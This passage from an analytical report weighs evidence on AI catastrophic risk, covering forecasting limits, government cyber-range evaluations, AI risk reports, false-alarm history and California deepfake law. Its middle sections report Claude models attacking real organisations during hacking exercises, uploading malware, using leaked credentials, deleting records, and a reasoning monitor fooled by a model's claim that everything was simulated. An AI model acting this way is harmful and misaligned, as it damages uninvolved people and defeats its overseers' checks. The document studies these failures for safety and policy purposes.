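Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such numbers in policy because forecasters lack both a *reference class*, meaning a set of similar past cases, and a tested theory that could take its place. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large impacts occur because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has a theory like that for how technology and governments will develop.

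That leaves the forecaster's track record, which provides very little evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of some disaster, another gives one in a million, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0001. For an ordinary event that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 70 and 75 per cent differ by 0.0275, which is 275 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which forecaster was better. A community of forecasters could therefore overestimate every remote danger a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

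People who expect AI to change the world may be more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If so, surveys of these groups would produce worrying numbers whether or not the danger was real, which would make the numbers weak evidence of it.

This is a strong case against putting 3 per cent, or any lower figure, into a cost-benefit formula. Narayanan and Kapoor say the superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than the AI experts', if anyone's do. They also say that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable and meaningful, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the four AI milestones scored in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but no reference class or tested theory supports that claim either.

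Tokson's alternative, estimating each step towards extinction separately, still gives very wide ranges. But it has become more useful since 2024 because researchers now have data on some of the steps.

Lohn suggests asking experts for more than one number. Suppose three sides of a die are visible, one marked with a star and two blank. One side of six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance about the hidden sides.

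An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent could mean two very different things. One expert might be 25 per cent certain that it will happen and 75 per cent certain that it will not. Another might assign 0.1 per cent to evidence for it, 0.3 per cent to evidence against it, and 99.6 per cent to the unknown. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is 1 to 3 in both cases. The first answer would give a government grounds to act on the risk directly, while the second would give it more reason to pay for research. Reporting the unknown share separately would stop a guess made in near-total ignorance from looking like a measured risk, though it would not improve the underlying judgements.

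### Cyberattacks as a measured capability

Until recently, people who warned that an AI system could break into a company's network on its own had to rely mostly on argument. A *capability evaluation*, which tests what a system can do whether or not it has caused real harm, can replace part of that argument with a measurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help.

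In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The testers had deliberately built the network so that the attack could be completed, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

They left no such route in their next major test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has much stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and its GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared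 with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several test conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, because it wanted to measure what the models could do rather than what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have.

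The test may have been harder in other respects, because the simulated network had no cloud systems and no employees to deceive, so there were fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test may be able to do more. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A bigger limitation is that all 12 attempts were against the same network, so they show that the model can beat that network reliably, but not what share of real companies it could beat. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, covers real software and hardware and reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "hard", up from 17 per cent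 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

Even with these limits, the Zero Energy result is very good evidence for one step of the argument, because a model that couldn't break into a hardened network on its own would be very unlikely to do so 12 times in a row. Progress has also been faster than the warning suggested. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That change raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Newer models then exceeded the second projection too.

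A model's hacking ability is unusually easy to test because testers can follow an attack on a simulated network almost to the end without hurting anyone. For a biological attack, they can check whether a model helps novices with particular laboratory steps, but they have to stop well short of making a weapon. The evidence on biological misuse therefore covers less of the path to catastrophe, and claims about the rest have to depend on argument.

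There is even less evidence on loss of control. AISI's testers told the models to attack, so the results do not show whether a model would attack a network without authorisation.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Some evidence on that point came from tests that went wrong. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left the models connected by mistake.

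The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the exercise as covering it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task.

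When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He compared the incidents with a case in which an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had described that case as more about containment than about an attacker, and he thought the lessons were the same.

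Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on the recorded runs. Its researchers restarted the models partway through and altered the evidence they were shown. Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued the attack in most of the repeats, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing the task.

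In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This case also counts against blaming the faulty connection alone.

How rare such behaviour seems depends on which test runs one counts. Anthropic found the first three incidents among 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But most of those runs presumably lacked the conditions that led to the incidents: a task the model could not solve within the rules and an open route to the outside. When researchers simulated those conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The models may have recognised that they were in simulations, so these percentages might not hold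 for real systems.

The incidents are strong evidence that existing safety checks miss serious problems. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors would have caught the attack, a difference that arguments about whether monitoring works in principle could not have revealed.

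The incidents are much weaker evidence of the kind of AI described in most warnings about extinction, a system that hides its own long-term goals and resists correction. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. A merely reckless model would have behaved the same way, so the incidents should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely hidden goals are. They also don't rule out such goals, since a model that hid them well would be less likely to turn up in a search. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

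We cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe from near misses either. The four AI incidents comprise only seven runs, and nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each one that kills people. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because they have thousands of observations and a known relationship between size and frequency. The blogger titotal similarly argues, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's systems.

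### Why a finding of low risk expires

AI companies also publish overall judgements of how dangerous their models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that a *misaligned* model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, would help cause a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's next reports applied the same kind of analysis to newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

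Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with three linked claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without anyone noticing, and safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company lists reasons it could be wrong, including that capabilities might jump suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than its researchers think.

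METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

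How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its training reliably makes it trustworthy, developers may be able to train the next one the same way. But a finding that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe applies only to models of about that skill. Suppose a model would have to handle tasks four times as long before it became dangerous. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February for hacking, that margin would last about nine months. METR's review appeared three months after the July models it covered, when about a third of the margin would have gone.

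Tests used to show that AI capabilities are limited are also becoming less informative. It is reassuring when every model fails a test and concerning when some pass, but once they all pass, the results reveal little about how much more the models can do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on a more open-ended task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

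Reviews of a related danger show how quickly a judgement can become outdated. If AI systems automate AI research, capabilities could rise faster than people can check them. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This warning came nearly four months after the models, which limits its use because the next generation may already be in training.

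Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Alongside the November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other researchers cannot check how well the evidence supports them.

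Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a more basic problem than access is the lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims, which are often too vague to verify, and more effort producing and publishing new evidence.

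### Intent, access, defences and scale

A model that can break into a network is still several steps away from causing a catastrophe, and researchers have measured little of what happens in those steps.

Catastrophic harm from AI requires either a person who intends it (misuse) or a model that causes it unprompted (loss of control). Tests of a model cannot show how many people would want to use it for mass destruction, or how many of them lack only the skill it supplies. Researchers can study a model's own tendencies to assess the risk of loss of control, but the two newer Claude models took harmful actions in the simulations only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers therefore don't know what these models would do if they took their surroundings to be real.

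A malicious person also needs access to a capable model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than AISI's testers faced and offers broader hacking help only to users it has vetted. Those barriers do not apply to models that anyone can download and modify. In AISI's internal hacking tests in 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps so quickly. Restricting access may therefore delay misuse by months rather than years. Access also matters for loss of control, but there it depends on the permissions and passwords that operators give the model.

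Defences could stop an attack that works in a simulation. AISI's result doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra during its 15 hours inside a network and shut it out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders for this reason. RAND's researchers also saw one model exploit the progress that a different model had made in a target system, so a company that only partly cleans up after one attack may be easier to attack again. Safeguards on the models themselves can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

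Scale is the least-studied step. At $168 per successful run, attacking a thousand networks as easy as AISI's would cost $168,000, so money would not prevent a large campaign. A thousand separate break-ins might amount to an expensive crime wave, but far fewer could be a disaster if they disabled electricity or hospitals for weeks. The harm depends on how many organisations share the same weakness and how fast they can recover, which a test on one simulated company cannot measure. Loss of control would also require a model to keep going while people tried to stop it. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of a model working alone for 10 to 34 hours, so the incidents provide no evidence about what thousands of copies could do together over several months.

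## What past warnings show about untested ones

When direct evidence about a catastrophe is lacking, people often judge a new warning by how earlier ones turned out. Casado cited past warnings about GPT-2 and election deepfakes when he argued that governments should not rush to regulate AI. In its simplest form, the argument is that AI experts predicted serious harm from deepfakes, the harm did not come, and so people should also discount their warnings about weapons and loss of control.

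We can reasonably learn something from a track record, but how much depends on how often warnings turn out to be false and how closely the catastrophe warnings resemble the deepfake ones.

### How often warnings prove false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a health or environmental risk that was not real. They accepted only four as false alarms: the US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

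Of the other 84 cases, 28 were real risks, such as acid rain and mercury in fish. The science was still unsettled in 32, and in 11 no government had regulated anything. In seven, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six, a precaution might create a new danger.

Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few works supplied most of the list. More than a quarter of the cases appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by ACSH, an American group that campaigns against what it sees as exaggerated health fears. Such authors had a reason to list as many scares as they could, even doubtful ones.

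The figure of four in 88 is therefore the share of false-alarm accusations that proved correct. Estimating how often warnings are false would require a sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their method cannot support that comparison because they did not count missed warnings in the same way.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and there was at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk was absent. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and vaccination rates in the UK fell, but no government had restricted the vaccine.

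The share of false alarms depends heavily on how cases are classed. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as simply real or false, 12.5 per cent were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share would rise to 35 per cent. If another 32 unsettled cases also proved false, it would reach 63 per cent.

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for treating some highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the earlier version used the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. Criteria like that could lead to false alarms being counted as real risks. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other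 researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by their main finding.

Regulators in the past mostly demanded strong evidence before they acted, which Hansen and Tickner suggest is one reason they found so few false alarms. If so, governments that acted on weaker evidence would raise more false alarms, and even a perfect count of past cases would underestimate how many.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*. He considered 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. This is a better estimate than four in 88 because critics of regulation did not compile his list of cases, though it covers only warnings that became controversial.

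Mazur also looked for features that could have distinguished the two groups at the time. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of hype made no difference. There were important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she made as a writer rather than as a research scientist.

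### Missed warnings and a costly false alarm

Governments took decades to act on the best-known missed warnings. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. Researchers in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Fifteen years later, as Casper and colleagues recount, a cancer doctor was still telling the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

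Tobacco companies encouraged this kind of delay. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organise the company's campaign against urgent action. He later broke with the company and called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues describe the same strategy in disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries backed biased research and then argued that the evidence was too weak to act on.

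This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more proof, but it is not evidence that any present warning is true. A company facing an expensive rule would probably ask for more research whether or not its product was dangerous, so the request should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. People also remember the tobacco campaign because smoking did turn out to kill, and they would be much less likely to remember a company that asked for proof and turned out to be right.

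Governments acted sooner on the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists calculated that chlorine from CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs worldwide, although scientists were still working out what had caused the hole. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that the prediction led people to look for the damage.

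The ozone warning was speculative in 1974, but chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and measure how much CFC was in the air. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans fairly cheaply, so the first ban would have cost little if the chemists had been wrong.

The swine flu campaign of 1976 began with a warning that also seemed well founded. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. Their virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner, no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

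The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign because of 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the total cost was roughly $225 million.

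The decision looks more reasonable given the possible loss. The milder of the two previous flu pandemics, in 1968, had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar cost, a $135 million campaign was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. At the campaign's eventual cost, the threshold would have been nearly 12 per cent. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

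The officials' handling of the alternatives is harder to defend. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. Before the campaign began, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Stockpiling the vaccine would have preserved some of the benefit of delaying the decision while such evidence came in.

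### The reference class problem

These cases might seem to offer a way to estimate how likely a warning about AI is to be true. Planners do something similar when they use *reference class forecasting* to estimate the cost of a railway. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes it, the planner picks a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results and places the new project within it. This corrects for optimism because the planner no longer relies only on expectations about how the new railway will go.

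The method works well when it is clear which past projects are similar. But any event belongs to many groups, which can give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is especially awkward for an event that can happen only once. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) explains that data cannot give such an event one unambiguous probability, so people group it with events they consider similar and use that group's rate.

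Changing the definition of probability does not remove the problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that almost every interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats a probability as a model's prediction, so it is unsurprising that different groupings give different answers. However, a legislator still has to decide which model to use.

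For warnings of an AI catastrophe, the choice of group can produce almost any answer.

| Group of past warnings | Share that proved false | Why these cases are in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Media panics: famous warnings that AI disinformation would spread or swing elections | Most | They attracted a lot of attention |
| Toxic substances and similar hazards: Hansen and Tickner's clearly real or clearly false cases | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | Someone had called them false alarms |
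| Controversies over technology and health, 1948–1971 | 13 of 31 (42%) | They became public disputes |
| Engineering failures: ignored warnings before famous disasters | None | A disaster followed |
| Predictions of human extinction | All | Nobody would survive to record a correct one |

The last two rows would look the same however reliable such warnings were. People who study the Challenger disaster, for example, learn that managers ignored engineers' warnings, but few people study the launches where engineers worried and nothing went wrong.

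*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a plausible case for grouping AI with engineering failures. It applies research on earlier technological disasters to AI companies and argues that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, because the pressures that cause the drift also affect the procedures. That is a good reason not to trust a safety process merely because a company has followed it. But to estimate how likely a disaster is, researchers would also need to know how many organisations under similar pressures never had one.

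Nuclear weapons are another popular comparison, mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews such comparisons and lists important differences, including that AI is software and that private companies lead its development. It also notes that nuclear history is a single case. One case can suggest what might go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

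None of the groups in the table should settle the matter. Past cases are more useful for working out why a warning failed and then checking whether the same reason applies to the next one.

### Comparing deepfakes with catastrophic risks

The deepfake warnings were only partly wrong, because deepfakes may have had small effects and precautions may have prevented some harm. Even if all of the warnings had been wrong, their failure would be strong evidence about catastrophic risk in some respects and weak evidence in others.

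The warnings differ partly in who made them. Some of the best-known forecasts about AI disinformation came from an author, a police agency and a survey of experts and business leaders. The catastrophe warnings have more support from specialists. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the number of leading experts who signed it, many of them independent of industry, as a reason to take the warning seriously.

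Mazur's more reliable warnings came from ordinary research, though, and a signed statement is not a research finding. By his standard, AISI's measurements of what models can do to a network deserve more weight than the statement, although AISI is also part of a government.

Some people and companies made both kinds of warning, and their mistakes about disinformation should count against them. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, with half of all warnings coming true, or alarmist, with one in ten coming true. The forecaster's next warning then has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If it proves false, the chance for the one after that falls to 24 per cent, which is a real drop but too small to justify ignoring the forecaster. Ten versions of the same deepfake forecast should count as little more than one mistake, because they all failed for the same reason. A forecaster's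 mistakes are even weaker evidence about warnings from other people.

It matters more whether AI removes the main obstacle to the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that for election deepfakes, that obstacle was reaching an audience, and that AI did not remove it.

The deepfake warnings failed because deepfakes did not find an audience, but that reason does not apply to cyberattacks, since a criminal breaking into a well-defended network doesn't need one. The obstacle to such attacks is that skilled hackers are scarce and expensive, and in AISI's tests a model supplied their skill cheaply. The deepfake precedent might apply to biological weapons if the main obstacle is obtaining materials or working in a laboratory rather than knowing what to do. The obstacles to loss of control include the permissions people give a model and their ability to shut it down. Nobody has shown that these would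 hold, and the deepfake precedent has no bearing on whether they would.

The two dangers also differ in how many chances people get to learn. Dozens of countries held elections in 2024, more have voted since, and forecasters could revise their views each time. Most cyberattacks are survivable, so they also offer many chances to learn. An AI that escapes human control may offer few or none. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes an extreme version of this position, arguing that a superintelligent AI would not make the clumsy mistakes that give people time to stop it. It also argues that any warning disaster would come from a weaker AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, companies might argue for building better AI quickly as a defence.

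That claim assumes that AI will go from harmless mistakes to flawless execution without a long, visible period in between. The Anthropic models that attacked real systems in 2026 were clumsy enough for investigators to reconstruct what they had done, and developers changed their practices afterwards. So some learning is possible, although nobody knows whether it will apply to much more capable models. If 60 elections pass without a deepfake deciding one, observers can at least put an upper bound on the risk. The inference from deepfakes fails for a system that could overpower its operators, because observers have no trials of such a system from which to calculate a similar bound.

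The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an untested drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The earlier warnings were reasonable because the risk rose with each dose and nobody knew where the limit was.

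Alexander also shows how much credibility someone should lose after a failed warning. If a person is evenly divided between a theory that each step carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster and a theory that it carries none, three safe steps should lower their belief in the first theory only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If that theory had put the risk at 90 per cent per step, belief in it should fall to 0.1 per cent. By this reasoning, the magazine article that called a tidal wave of misinformation "almost certain" should lose far more credibility than a forecaster who gave it a small chance.

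His argument depends on the risk rising. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and AI systems are clearly becoming more capable, but defences can improve too. The warning that "it might happen this time" could also become impossible to refute. Forecasters can avoid that by giving a probability of harm for each new generation of models and letting others score their forecasts.

Reversibility affects how likely a harm must be to justify action. A country can hold another election in a few years, and a court can order a new vote sooner, although voters may lose trust in the meantime. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, records the pessimists' view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave "no second chance". Permanence does not make a harm more likely, but it lowers the threshold for acting because less can be done once the harm has occurred.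 Someone could therefore lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe because the deepfake warnings failed and still find it high enough to justify action, even if the same probability of an election harm would be too low.

Finally, analogies are less necessary when people can measure early signs of the danger itself. Deepfakes were a poor early sign because researchers could see that they were convincing but could not measure whether they would change votes. AISI's results on cyberattacks measure the danger more directly, so there is little reason to adjust them for what happened in an election. Tests provide less evidence about biological misuse and loss of control, so past warnings have more influence on estimates of those risks.

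Early signs can also weaken a warning, as the British volunteers' mild symptoms did in 1976. A government that pays for such tests has to be willing to relax its precautions when the results are reassuring.

### From a base rate to a decision

The same false-alarm rate can support acting in one case and waiting in another. Suppose nine in ten warnings of a certain kind prove false, so the next one has a 10 per cent chance of being true. That is well above the 2 per cent threshold for a cheap rule that a government must adopt now or never, but below the 17 per cent threshold that applied when the government could wait, learn the truth and lose only a tenth of the protection.

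The figure of 10 per cent applies only to a warning about which nothing else is known, and one good test can matter more than the whole history of similar warnings. A test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise the probability to 53 per cent, above both thresholds. Equally strong evidence against the danger would lower it to about 1 per cent, below both.

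The calculation also treats each warning as if it were the only one. Suppose there are 100 such warnings, 10 are true, and each rule costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 if its warning is true. Acting on all of them costs 100 and averts 500, which is worthwhile. If only one warning were true, acting on all of them would still cost 100 but avert only 50.

Governments seldom have the money or staff to act on 100 warnings. If a government can adopt only 20 rules, it should choose those that avert the largest expected loss for their cost. It may then pass over a warning with a 10 per cent chance of being true, even if that warning would justify a rule by itself, in favour of others with a 30 per cent chance. In practice, the threshold for acting rises with the number of good warnings.

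The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list several hidden assumptions in a policy of erring towards caution, including that acting has no significant opportunity cost and that removing a suspected hazard creates no significant new risk. The second assumption was false for nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could also form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

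After several expensive false alarms, fewer people may cooperate with the next precaution, even if the evidence for it is better. Governments can limit this by stating the probability of harm when they act, so that the public does not mistake a precaution against a 10 per cent risk for a prediction that the harm will occur.

One measure can address several warnings, so acting on another warning does not always add to the burden. Requiring tests before a model is released produces evidence about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A ban aimed at one of these dangers usually does much less about the others, so it needs stronger evidence for that particular danger.

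## The evidence that AI rules and courts demand

A ban needs stronger evidence than a duty to run tests, and several legal systems already make that distinction. This table lists the standards now in use for AI, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Restricting political speech in the United States | A real problem, and proof that milder measures would fail |
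| Banning a product as a precaution in the European Union | A scientific assessment that shows more than a hypothetical risk |
| Taking a precaution under a company's own safety policy | A test result, a failure to rule out danger, or a forecast |
| Making developers publish and report on their safety work | Mainly the size of the model and the company |
| Forcing a company to withdraw a model under US export controls | Unclear |

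### Strict scrutiny of California's deepfake laws

American courts apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it as well. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and a statement does not lose that protection merely because it is false. A state that bans election deepfakes therefore has to defend both its account of the harm and its choice of a ban.

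Governor Newsom signed two such laws on 17 September 2024, twelve days before vetoing SB 1047. AB 2839 banned deceptive digital content about candidates and voting in the 120 days before an election, and let anyone who received it sue. AB 2655 required platforms with more than a million Californian users to remove such content when someone reported it. Newsom had publicly attacked a video by Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls sued minutes after the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

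Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 that October and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes. The state's findings cited the Biden robocall, and its expert described research suggesting that deepfakes can influence voters' choices or keep them at home. That was enough to establish a risk. Mendez did not require an example of a deepfake that had changed an election result, and nobody has measured how many people the robocall kept from voting.

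The law failed because of its remedy. Mendez thought California could have banned only lies about when, where and how to vote, or only falsehoods that actually cause interference or intimidation. It could also have allowed only harmed candidates to sue. Defamation and privacy law already covered some of the damage. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for rebuttals to catch up, but the plaintiffs' expert pointed to existing tools such as Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checks on X. California had no substantial evidence that such measures would fail.

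Mendez did count the lack of actual harm against the law in one respect. AB 2839 covered content "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects, even if it fooled nobody. Fraud and defamation law usually require real damage, so Mendez called California's standard "speculative and prophylactic" and refused to treat it as an extension of those older exceptions to free speech. The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but Mendez wrote that this would "kill the joke", and on many videos the required text would have filled the screen.

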